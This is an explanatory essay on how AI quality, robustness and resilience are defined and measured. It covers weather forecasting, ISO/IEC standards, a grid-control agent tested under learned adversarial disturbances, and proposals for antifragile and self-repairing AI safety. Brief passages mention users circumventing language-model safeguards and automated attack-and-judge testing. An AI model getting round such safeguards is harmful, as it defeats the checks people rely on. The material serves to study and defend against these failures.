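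Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing weather models on events that broke local records. A later event counted as a record if it exceeded the most extreme value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew steadily with the margin by which an event broke the record.

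Part of this result comes from how the AI models express uncertainty, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that they cannot go beyond their training data. These models give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, which is 3 degrees too low every time the record falls. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes predicts the extreme.

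Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also testing cases in which the forecast, not the weather, had broken the record. HRES still performed better, but this test doesn't remove the difference between an average and a single simulation. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that on record-breaking days HRES predicted higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases. An ensemble is a set of forecasts showing different ways the weather could develop. Even a physics model therefore looks worse on records when its forecasts are averaged.

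Newer AI models also produce ensembles, which allows a fairer comparison. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced this share to 9–16% for the physics ensemble, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI models'.

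*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on 2022 temperature and wind, using a score that covers both the probability of breaking a record and the margin. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. The wind results were less clear, and one of the four was worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

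For heat far beyond the old record, the AI ensembles' lead grew to 55–62%. This lead is less impressive than it appears, because there were only 28 such cases, some of which may have come from the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI ensembles gained mostly by giving fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases where the heat did occur, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble. For cold, the AI ensembles did better on the extreme events that actually happened.

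Which cases count as records depends on the weather data used. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record heat cases for 2022 in one standard reconstruction of the weather and 795,818 in another, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models' advantage over the physics ensemble became inconsistent when measured against the reconstruction that had favoured them less. They outperformed it again when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which is probably the best evidence that the advantage is real.

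Forecasts of tropical cyclones have improved similarly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble about 90% of the time, but its predicted peak winds were still too weak. Google DeepMind's specialised cyclone model has largely fixed this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialised model's wind forecasts three days ahead were more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model by 3.75 knots. Its average error in storm position five days ahead was 230 km in 2023 and 2024, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model's forecasts in the 2025 season.

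Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. The results do challenge that view if "extreme" means rare. But the model did well partly because the researchers trained it on a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, which gave it more to learn from about strong storms. Its better forecasts therefore don't show what happens when a model has never seen a strong storm at all, which is what Sun and colleagues had asked.

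The tests on broken records do not fully answer the question either, because a record for one place may be familiar from another. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be because it resembled past extremes in other regions. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closer by testing whether StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms, can produce storms more extreme than any in its training data. The developers withheld some storms from training and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each. However, they gave it each storm's initial rainfall and instructed it to produce an extreme storm. Even a clear success would not settle the question for forecasting, where a model has to predict an extreme storm without that instruction.

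## Quality: meeting stated requirements

Software engineers define quality as meeting both stated and implied needs. A hospital buying a diagnosis program has to decide beforehand what the program must do, and an engineer would advise writing those requirements down. "At least 93% accuracy on each of our three scanners" is a stated need. The hospital also needs the program not to attach one patient's result to another patient's scan, but this need is implied because nobody is likely to write it down.

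*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines quality more narrowly, counting only specified requirements. It also distinguishes product quality from quality in use, which is how well the system lets people reach their goals effectively, safely, efficiently and with trust. For example, a program that delivers accurate diagnoses a day after the patient has gone home may have good product quality, but its quality in use is poor.

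Quality assurance is the planned work of setting requirements and producing evidence that the system meets them. The hospital would list the scanners it supports and set a minimum accuracy for each. Somebody would then test the program on scans from every machine, record the data and the results, and repeat the test while the program is in use. If the hospital sees the results before it sets the minimum, it may start to find 92% acceptable.

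### The ISO/IEC 25059 quality model

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) adapts a general model of software quality to AI. A quality model is a list of characteristics, each divided into sub-characteristics. Customers can use it to check whether their requirements have left something out.

The standard classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability and defines it as the degree to which an AI system keeps its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances", including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs and external interference. This classification is awkward because reliability, in the general definition reproduced in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, concerns specified functions under specified conditions. Robustness therefore covers a wider range of conditions than the characteristic it belongs to. Its listed circumstances even include conditions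 "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability". The definition makes robustness a matter of degree, so it does not require a system to withstand everything. But it gives neither a domain nor a tolerance, so it cannot be tested as written.

Functional correctness means giving correct results with the needed precision. ISO/IEC kept this definition from ordinary software and added a note that AI systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. The note changes what counts as a defect. A payroll program that miscalculates one person's tax has a mistake that should be fixed, but one misread scan alone does not show that a classifier with an expected accuracy of 96% is defective. The requirement has to specify an error rate, so ISO/IEC asks for careful measurement of both correct and incorrect results. It also warns that functional correctness, robustness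 and efficiency can trade off against each other.

Security is a separate characteristic, which arc42's table defines as giving people and other systems access only to the data they are authorised to have. Under the 2023 edition, the panda picture is therefore a robustness problem, because the standard lists adversarial inputs under robustness and submitting a picture requires no unauthorised access, though the hospital's security specialist would probably object to this classification. The draft of the second edition, available as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), makes the boundary less clear by listing "resistance" under security. It also puts recoverability next to robustness under reliability, and makes safety a characteristic of its own. The draft has nine characteristics and more than 40 sub-characteristics, so its definition of quality includes concepts close to robustness, resilience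 and security.

ISO/IEC had a practical reason to revise the standard so soon, as *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* points out, because the 2023 edition was based on a 2011 version of the general software model that is no longer in use. The new draft follows the current version and adds a model for AI services and a sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability. Its definition of robustness is unchanged. National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026, and arc42 lists a final draft as the coming replacement, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

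The 2023 edition contains no metrics, so a hospital using it would know to consider robustness but not what to measure. ISO is preparing a companion standard that would supply measures for the whole quality model. A separate series already goes further on robustness in neural networks.

### From a definition to a test

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has some robustness property. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test a network on samples. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3 in December 2025. Voting has closed, but ISO still lists the document as under development, and it does not appear to have been published.

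The draft of Part 3 repeats the phrase "under any circumstances" but, unlike the quality model, requires testers to define and document the intended domain. Testers can choose disturbances, which the draft calls perturbations, from the top down or from the bottom up. In the top-down method, they break the domain into parts, which for a self-driving car might be weather, lighting and road conditions. In the bottom-up method, they start with failures observed in the field and group them into kinds of disturbance that nobody had listed. Testers should begin with the top-down method because there are no failures to study before the system exists.

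In this draft, "performance" means how well a system works in typical conditions. ISO/IEC reserved "robustness" for how well it works in "alternate, extreme, or any other unexpected or unwanted conditions". A program that often misreads ordinary scans therefore has a performance problem, which is separate from its robustness. The same measurement can be used to study either one. Engineers who compare accuracy on scans with and without some common feature are analysing performance if they want to improve the program, and assessing robustness if they want to know whether an unwanted feature reduces its accuracy.

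The draft then divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions within the system's intended use. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, these include background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions that typically fall outside the intended use, such as Austrian German. A developer may test the software on Austrian speakers without promising that it will work for them, because users still benefit from knowing how it would perform.

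A different mix of familiar inputs also counts as out-of-domain. Suppose the software transcribes 96% of men's sentences correctly and 90% of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, its overall accuracy is 93%. If 80% of the speakers are men, overall accuracy rises to 94.8%, and if 80% are women, it falls to 91.2%, though accuracy for each group stays the same.

Adversarial inputs are harder to classify. The draft puts them in-domain, presumably because a slightly altered photograph still looks like an ordinary one. Yet a tester who samples the domain at random would almost never find adversarial noise. The German examples and the panda picture need quite different tests, even though all except the Austrian speakers count as in-domain.

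Testers have to set a threshold for each disturbance in advance and justify it in writing. The draft offers three main ways to reach a verdict, shown here with invented thresholds for the hospital.

| Method | What testers measure | The program passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Accuracy on the old scanner minus accuracy on a new one | The drop is below 3 points |
| Targeted test | Share of scans whose diagnosis changes when testers blur them slightly | Fewer than 2% change |
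| Statistical reliability | Estimated probability that random noise changes a diagnosis | The probability is below one in a million |

The performance drop is the simplest measure, but the hospital also needs a requirement for performance on the old scanner. Otherwise, a supplier could pass by making the system perform worse on that scanner, which would shrink the drop.

Under the 3/n rule, a statistical reliability claim of one failure in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. Multi-level splitting, a family of methods cited in the draft, needs far fewer. Testers first estimate how often noise moves a scan's score slightly towards the wrong diagnosis. Among those cases, they estimate how often it moves the score further, and so on until the diagnosis changes. They then multiply the estimates. Six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give one in a million, and a few thousand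 runs per step may be enough. The result is only as accurate as the testers' description of the noise, and it does not show the hospital how often a real scanner produces noise of that kind.

The draft also suggests treating low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. This is doubtful, because the program that gave confident but wrong answers on the hospital's new scanner would score well on such a measure.

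Testing continues after the program goes into use. Engineers should check the program again if they move it to hardware that does arithmetic less precisely. Operators have to collect fresh data regularly and apply the original thresholds to it, and they have to do this more often where the risk is high. If a network keeps learning during use, they have to test it on both the new data and the old to see whether it has lost an earlier skill. The draft also recommends a final assessment when a network retires, to help whoever designs its replacement.

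### The case for quality as the main term

All this testing for robustness takes place inside a larger routine of requirements and evidence. Why not name the aim after the routine? The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most harm from AI systems comes from ordinary defects.
2. Written requirements let people check whether a system has failed.
3. Written requirements let people assign responsibility when it does.

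If these claims are true, anyone who wants safer AI should mainly want better requirements and better evidence, with robustness as one requirement among several.

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* collects well-known failures, including unfair credit decisions, chatbots that misinformed customers and fatal crashes of autonomous vehicles. It usefully points out that an AI system can do harm while running as built, by giving a wrong answer. But these failures are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of harm comes from ordinary defects. Also, the first common feature the review identifies is that AI systems may go wrong outside the conditions in their training and test data, which is what many robustness researchers study.

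Whether the premise is true also depends on what "ordinary" means. Buying a new scanner is an ordinary event, and forgetting to mention it in the requirements is an ordinary mistake, but the scans were unfamiliar to the program. If such cases count as ordinary defects, the premise is probably true of the number of incidents, but it could still be false of total harm if a few rare failures are bad enough.

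The second premise is stronger. A tester can check whether a program scores "at least 93% on each scanner", but "the program should be robust" doesn't specify what to test. The check needs enough data, though. Suppose a program's true accuracy on a new scanner is 91%. It has about a one in five chance of scoring 93% or more by luck on a test of 200 scans, but only about a 0.1% chance on 2,000 scans. The draft of Part 3 compares the measured drop with the threshold, so a program that should fail can pass a small test.

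The standards also do not set the threshold. Under the draft of Part 3, it depends on the task, the context and good practice, which is sensible because no single number would suit both tumour detection and spam filtering. However, two suppliers could follow the same procedure and commit to very different thresholds, so a customer has to check the number as well as the certificate.

Written requirements help most in assigning responsibility. If the program scores 90% on a supported scanner, the supplier has not met the requirement. If the hospital used a scanner that the supplier had ruled out, the hospital has to explain why. If the requirements don't mention scanners, whoever wrote them left a gap, and that person can be identified from the records.

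Organisations can also apply stated requirements to themselves. EN 18286, a European standard published in July 2026, sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* presents it as a way to turn legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the AI Act requires controls over areas such as risk management, validation and technical documentation.

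But a well-run process does not guarantee a good product. A company can document every step of development and still produce a program that misses tumours. Once requirements determine who is blamed for a failure, a supplier also has a reason to promise as little as possible, for instance by supporting only one of the hospital's three scanners. The hospital would then clearly be responsible for failures on the other two, but its patients would be no safer.

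Even if all three premises are true, they support putting more effort into quality assurance, and making "quality" the main term needs a further argument. The best one is that quality covers failures that robustness leaves out. The classifier that was right 55% of the time on every scanner was perfectly robust but a poor diagnosis program. The strongest objection is that quality is so broad. Under the draft second edition, it includes how easily people can install a system and how engaging they find it, so a team told to improve quality might do nothing about extreme inputs.

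### Conditions nobody wrote down

Requirements are hardest to write for conditions nobody foresaw, and those conditions may matter most under extreme inputs. For example, a hospital can hardly require accuracy on a type of scanner that no one has invented.

A defender of quality might answer that the definition includes implied needs. The hospital obviously needed a program that would keep working after a change of equipment, so the program was of poor quality whether or not anyone had stated that need. This fairly describes what went wrong, but it undermines the argument's second premise, that requirements can be checked, because nobody can test for an implied need until somebody states it.

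Monitoring is a better answer. When the program fails on a new scanner, engineers add that scanner to the requirements and test for it from then on, so the list grows from the bottom up. Much ordinary software became dependable this way. The method works if people notice the first failure and the harm it does is tolerable, and if there are few enough surprises that they eventually run out. With a heavy tail, they don't run out.

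The hospital can also write a requirement for what the program does when given unfamiliar input. The draft of Part 3 allows this because it accepts organisational means of achieving robustness, such as handing control to an operator, in which case testers assess whether the system detects the unusual condition. The hospital might require the program to flag 99% of scans from unsupported machines and no more than 2% of normal ones. At 100 normal scans a day, that would send about two to a human reader unnecessarily, which seems acceptable. However, testers can confirm the 99% rate only for the unsupported machines they have.

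The objection is correct, but it is a poor reason to prefer "robustness", because a robustness claim needs a stated domain, and it is just as hard to describe the unforeseen in a domain as in a requirement. The word "robustness" does have the advantage of directing attention beyond typical use. An engineer assessing out-of-domain robustness must at least ask what lies outside the domain, while one working through a list of requirements can finish it without asking that question.

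### When a good average hides a disaster

Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a rare, fast-growing tumour. Program A is right 96% of the time but misses every one of these tumours. Program B is right 94% of the time and finds them all. If the hospital requires 95% accuracy, it will buy program A.

In 10,000 scans, program A makes 400 errors, of which 10 are missed tumours. Program B makes 600 errors, none of them a missed tumour. If missing a tumour is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, A does 10,390 units of harm and B does 600. Someone applying the accuracy requirement would choose A, which does about 17 times as much harm as B.

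One could reply that this was a bad requirement, and that the hospital should have added another, such as finding at least 95% of the rare tumours, which program A would fail. Quality does not have to be measured by averages. The new draft of 25059 includes safety as a separate characteristic, and under the draft of Part 3, testers judge each part of the domain against its own threshold.

This reply works well for rare cases that people know about, although the evidence can be slow to gather. To be 95% confident that a program finds at least 95% of these tumours, testers need 59 examples without a miss. If one routine scan in 1,000 shows such a tumour, collecting 59 examples at 100 scans a day takes about 19 months. It is better to collect scans with these tumours from many hospitals, so that the test set has a much higher proportion of them than routine scans do.

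The reply does not work if nobody knows that the program misses this kind of tumour, or that the tumour is a distinct kind. Then no one writes the extra requirement, the average stays at 96%, and the hospital again faces a condition nobody foresaw. Someone has to look for the cases where the program fails badly before a requirement can cover them.

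## Resilience: losing function and getting it back

Some of the cases that a program gets badly wrong will surprise the hospital because nobody found them in advance. The harm depends on how soon staff notice, whether human readers have time to take over, and how long engineers need to restore the service. Most engineers would call a hospital resilient if it copes well with such failures. But under an influential definition from ecology, a system can be resilient even if it never settles back to normal.

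### Persistence in forests and lakes

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience, which ecologists had often treated as one property. Stability is a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its parts.

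Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on trees in eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare in between. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature balsam fir. Between outbreaks the fir crowded the spruce and birch, and the next outbreak gave them room again. The wide swings in budworm numbers make the forest very unstable, but Holling concluded that this instability makes it resilient, because the swings let all the species persist.

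Many engineers now use "resilience" to mean a quick return to normal, which is stability under these definitions. Gunderson (2000) noted that ecologists themselves had come to define resilience in two ways.

Holling's resilience depends on the boundary of a system's domain of attraction, his term for the set of conditions from which the system keeps going. The system is like a ball rolling around a bowl with a piece missing from the rim. The ball may roll a long way and still come back, but not if it goes through the gap. Holling proposed two measures of resilience, the area of the domain and the height of the rim's lowest point above the bottom of the bowl. He admitted that people would rarely know enough about a real ecosystem to calculate either.

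A system can look healthy until it crosses the boundary. Fishing fleets took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish from the Great Lakes for years before the populations suddenly collapsed. The fleets then fished less, but no population showed any sign of returning to its earlier level. Holling warned that managing a system for a steady maximum yield may shrink its domain, so that a rare event the system could once have absorbed destroys it.

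A hospital could make the same mistake if its diagnosis program worked well for two years and it then dismissed the staff who read scans. Its daily results would look as steady as before, but nobody would be left to take over if the program failed on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

Resilience in this sense can also be unwelcome. Holling includes insect pests among his examples of highly resilient populations because people find them hard to wipe out.

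### Woods's four senses

Engineers have since used the word more widely. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, sorted their uses into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (2015). He helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organisations and machines cope with surprises. The table gives his four senses with power-grid examples from Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, and adds the example of the hospital's unfamiliar scanner.

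| Sense | Power grid | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound: returning to normal function | Crews that quickly repair equipment | Engineers retrain the program on new scans |
| Robustness: continuing to work under stress | Composite poles that survive disasters | Developers train the program on many makes of scanner beforehand |
| Graceful extensibility: stretching to handle surprises | Backup generators | Human readers take over the unfamiliar scans |
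| Sustained adaptability: staying able to adapt as conditions change | Small local grids that support new functions | The hospital keeps a team that can retrain or replace its programs |

Improving a system in one sense can make it worse in another. Composite poles are stronger than wooden ones, but Eisenberg points out that they cost more and make recovery harder.

Woods uses "resilience" mainly to mean graceful extensibility. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past what it can handle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) recommends monitoring the risk of saturation, which compares a system's spare capacity with the demands it is about to face.

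Suppose the hospital takes 100 scans a day, and its program passes unfamiliar ones to human readers, who can handle 40 a day. A new scanner produces 30 unfamiliar scans a day, and the readers cope. A second new scanner raises the number to 60, so 20 scans a day go unread, and after a week 140 patients are waiting. The program is as accurate as before and its alarm still catches every unfamiliar scan, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. If the hospital had also tracked the readers' spare capacity, it would have known after the first scanner that they could handle only ten more scans a day.

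Woods thinks systems become brittle in three ways. They can run out of capacity. Groups within them can work against each other, as when one hospital department solves its overcrowding by sending patients to another. And organisations can explain away evidence that their usual approach has stopped working, which he thinks happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Resilience is therefore something people do, as Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb*. He objects to treating it as a state that a system achieves and then keeps. If he is right, a certificate issued when a hospital buys its program cannot show that the hospital is resilient, because resilience depends on what staff will be able to do later.

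### Is robustness part of resilience?

One of Woods's four senses of resilience is robustness, so people can easily mean different things by "resilience" without noticing. Two recent papers on wireless networks show how this happens. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, make robustness one of four parts of resilience. A robust system keeps working without changing its behaviour, while an adaptable one changes its behaviour to keep working. A survivable system drops below its intended performance and later returns to it, but stays above a stated minimum throughout. A recoverable system drops below that minimum and still returns.

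In *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025) associate robustness with known disturbances that engineers prepare for in advance, and resilience with unforeseen ones that a system must detect and adapt to while running. For example, a network might be robust to the loss of ten nodes but need resilience when it loses an eleventh. But Bennis and colleagues also call robustness a precursor that contributes to resilience.

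Much of this disagreement is only about words. Both teams would build a network that tolerates small faults, notices large ones and repairs itself. If a network never failed, Wang and colleagues could call it resilient, while someone who reserves the word for recovery would say that nobody had tested its resilience, even if they agreed on every fact about the network.

Robustness, as Freiesleben and Grote define it, can include recovery. The hospital can choose "correct diagnoses available again within 24 hours" as the target, the arrival of any of three new scanners as the modifier, and no exceptions as the tolerance. A hospital that meets this standard is robust, even if its program fails completely for the first 23 hours. Rebound is therefore one kind of robustness, with a target measured over a longer period. Adaptation is harder to fit into this definition. *The four cornerstones of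 resilience engineering* allows a resilient system to change how it works before, during or after a disturbance, and a system that changes enough may no longer have its original target.

A hospital also has to decide how to divide its budget between training data from every make of scanner and extra readers who can step in when the program fails. Bennis and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst conceivable failure wastes resources, and that some of the budget should go to detection and reconfiguration. The right share depends on how often surprises happen and how much harm they do before anyone can respond.

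### The area between two curves

The usual way to measure resilience as recovery starts with a graph of performance over time. One curve shows how the system would have performed normally and another how it performed after the disturbance. The area between them is the total loss:

A = ∫ (P₀(t) − P(t)) dt

P₀(t) is normal performance at time t, P(t) is performance after the disturbance begins, and the integral runs from the start of the disturbance to the end of the observation period. Engineers usually also report the recovery time and the depth of the loss, which is the largest gap between the curves. The following invented comparison shows why they need all three figures. Each program normally handles 100 scans a day correctly.

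| Program | Scans lost per day | Recovery time | Area after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 days | 120 scans |
| B | 10 | 12 days | 120 scans |
| C | 4 | Never recovers | 120 scans |

The three areas are equal, but the best program depends on the hospital. Program A is dangerous if the lost scans include emergencies and nobody else can read them. Program C looks the mildest on any single day, but after a year its area has grown to 1,460 scans, while the other two are still at 120. A supplier could therefore make C look much better by stopping the measurement early.

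The area also weights every unit of loss equally, so losing 60 scans in one day scores the same as losing one scan a day for 60 days. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this by setting a minimum level of performance and measuring separately how far and for how long a system falls below it. They also measure how long the system takes to collapse. A slower collapse is better because it gives people more time to act.

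### A power-grid agent under disturbance

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies measures like these to an AI agent running a small simulated electricity network with 14 buses, or connection points. At each five-minute step, the agent reads measurements of generation, demand and power flow, and can change how lines connect to prevent overloads. An episode lasts up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days, unless the grid fails first.

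The researchers changed only the measurements that the agent received, not the grid itself, so any damage came from the agent's own decisions. Random disturbances imitated missing or faulty readings, with a 20% to 100% chance of a new fault at each step. Gradient-based disturbances were small changes calculated to make the agent's best action look worse. Learned disturbances came from a second program trained to choose when and how to interfere.

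The agent's total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of their normal levels under the random and gradient-based disturbances, except when a new random fault occurred at every step. Under the learned disturbance, both fell below 30%, so testing with only random faults would have made the agent seem very robust when it wasn't.

The area measures give different results. The table shows averages over 35 episodes. The "reward area" compares the agent's rewards with and without the disturbance, and the "grid-state area" is based on how similar the grid's condition was in the two cases.

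| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward area per 1,000 steps | Grid-state area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 47.4 | 7.6 |
| Random, 40% | 14.8 | 145.9 | 9.8 |
| Random, 60% | 19.3 | 55.1 | 11.5 |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 111.4 | 12.0 |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 78.0 | 13.5 |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 109.3 | 10.3 |

By reward area, random disturbance at 40% is the worst of all, almost twice as bad as at 100%. Chance is the most likely explanation, because it's hard to see why more frequent faults would do less harm, especially as the number of changed actions rises steadily from 6 to 34. The disturbed agent's reward could differ from normal by 8 units or more in either direction at a single step, while an area of 146 per 1,000 steps averages only 0.146 per step. A few unusual episodes could therefore change the ranking.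 Tjhay and colleagues give no error bars that would settle the question.

The grid-state area looks much less noisy, since it rises with every increase in random faults. But it measures how much the grid's state differs from the original, and a different arrangement might be just as safe.

Both areas make the learned disturbance look moderate, which is harder to explain by noise. It ranks third by reward area and fourth by grid-state area, although the grid failed far sooner under it than under any other disturbance. This is probably because the areas per 1,000 steps cover only the time before the grid fails. If so, a blackout ends the measurement and adds nothing to the measured loss. A grid operator who looked only at the lowest reward would even have judged the learned disturbance to be the mildest, because reward fell less far below normal under it than under any other.

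One recovery measure, based on the state of the grid, did distinguish the learned disturbance from the others. Recovery took about 1,057 steps, or almost four days, under the learned disturbance, compared with 288 to 452 steps under the others. But Tjhay and colleagues measure recovery from the lowest point to the highest point that follows, which may not be a return to normal. Their experiment is a useful first attempt at measuring an agent's resilience, and a good reason to report survival alongside any recovery curve.

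### Getting better because of shocks

A system that recovers perfectly is as vulnerable to the next shock as it was to the last. In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that AI systems should instead become better at handling rare and unfamiliar events with each one they meet. They borrow the word "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb for systems that improve because of shocks.

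The argument has three premises:

1. Environments keep changing, so a system that passes a fixed test will face threats that the test did not include.
2. People's models of the world are incomplete, so some disasters will surprise them even if nothing changes.
3. Systems that never face new challenges can lose the ability to handle them.

The first premise is well supported. Jin and Lee point out that users often find ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update. The third premise is weaker as a general claim, because a trained model that nobody updates doesn't forget anything. It makes more sense for systems that keep learning, or for the people around them.

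For the second premise, Jin and Lee offer some mathematics. They define a "robustness gap" as the difference, in the real world, between the results of the best possible policy and those of the policy that looks best to people with a distorted view of the world:

Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π†ₜ)

V is the real value of a policy, π* is the best policy, and π†ₜ is the one that looks best at time t. Suppose a hospital chooses π†ₜ because it expects a value of 100 from it and only 95 from π*. The chosen policy is actually worth 60, because it misses rare disasters, and the hospital's estimate for π* is off by at most 10. π* is then worth at least 85, so the gap V(π*) − V(π†ₜ) is at least 25. More training won't close the gap if it relies on the same mistaken view of the world.

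Jin and Lee say this makes catastrophic failures inevitable in complex systems, but neither their theorem nor their history of surprising attacks on neural networks proves that. The theorem shows that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted view under which the policy that appears best is disastrous. People could therefore make such a mistake, and the history suggests that they often do.

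They would measure progress by averaging the gap over time:

R(T) = (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)) / T

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T increases, and fragile if R(T) rises. The system includes the people who update it, much as the Moorfields program could be said to have recovered only if engineers counted as part of the system.

The definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the gap is 10 in the first year and 5 in every later year. The average goes 10, 7.5, 6.7, 6.3, 6, and keeps falling, though the system stopped improving after its second year. A much safer system with gaps of 1, 1 and 2 counts as fragile because its average rises. The average also doesn't show why the gap shrank, so a system that improved through ordinary training, without any shocks, would count as antifragile too.

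Calculating the gap requires the best policy in the real world, which nobody knows. Jin and Lee allow a substitute, the best policy under the best model people can build. But both models might have the same blind spot, and then the measured gap would be small while the real one was large. Jin and Lee accept that antifragility is difficult to measure and that building such systems is an open problem.

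Jin and Lee's evidence is mostly analogy: muscles grow with exercise, vaccines strengthen the immune system, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. These analogies are less encouraging than they look, because exercise and vaccines work when the dose is small enough to survive, and bacteria become resistant as a population while huge numbers of them die. The closest examples from AI are projects in which people repeatedly search for inputs that fool a model and developers train the next version on them. Jin and Lee say these projects show only parts of antifragility, and they report no experiment in which a system became safer against shocks unlike those it had already encountered.

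The proposal depends on that kind of generalization. Jin and Lee say that an antifragile system would use each failure to prepare for similar threats, instead of patching one problem at a time. If a system can do this, a heavy tail of rare surprises would shrink quickly. If it learns to handle only the exact failures it has seen, the earlier arithmetic applies, and 9,500 repairs might reduce the failure rate from 1% to about 0.9%.

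### The "resistant and resilient" proposal

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed design in *R2AI*. The team, based mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, later presented the position at ICML 2026 as *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*. They use "resistance" to mean withstanding known threats, which is close to robustness, and "resilience" to cover recovering, adapting and improving after unforeseen ones.

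The design has a fast model that filters inputs and outputs, and a slow one that reasons about difficult cases and produces the answers. A "safety wind tunnel" tests both, using one program to invent attacks and another to judge whether the system's responses were safe. Failures in these tests and incidents from real use become training material, and the attacker improves along with the defences. Sun and colleagues compare this process to an immune system.

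They support it with a short proof. They call a system safe if it stays within a defined safety margin, and they make two assumptions:

1. At some point, developers can build a system that is within the margin.
2. Whenever a system is within the margin, there is a way to update it that keeps the next version within the margin.

By induction, every later version is safe. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If each update has a 99.9% chance of preserving safety instead of a guarantee, and there is one update a week, the chance that the system stays safe for ten years is 0.999^520, or about 59%.

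Sun and colleagues say AI systems will inevitably face risks beyond their safeguards, so they do not seem to expect the second assumption to hold without interruption. For these cases they add a mechanism called reset-and-recover. When the system does something unacceptable, it stops, its developers redefine the margin, and they rebuild a safe version using trusted parts of earlier ones. This is sensible engineering, and software teams do something similar when an update goes wrong. Recovery depends on someone noticing the failure, and on an earlier version also being safe under the new conditions.

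The wind tunnel would measure resistance by how well a system withstands attacks and distribution shifts, and resilience by how well it recovers from failures and learns from them. Sun and colleagues have not reported an experiment with the full design. They show that leading models score higher on capability tests than on safety tests, but this is weak evidence that safety is falling behind, because the two kinds of test don't share a common scale.

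### Failures that cannot be undone

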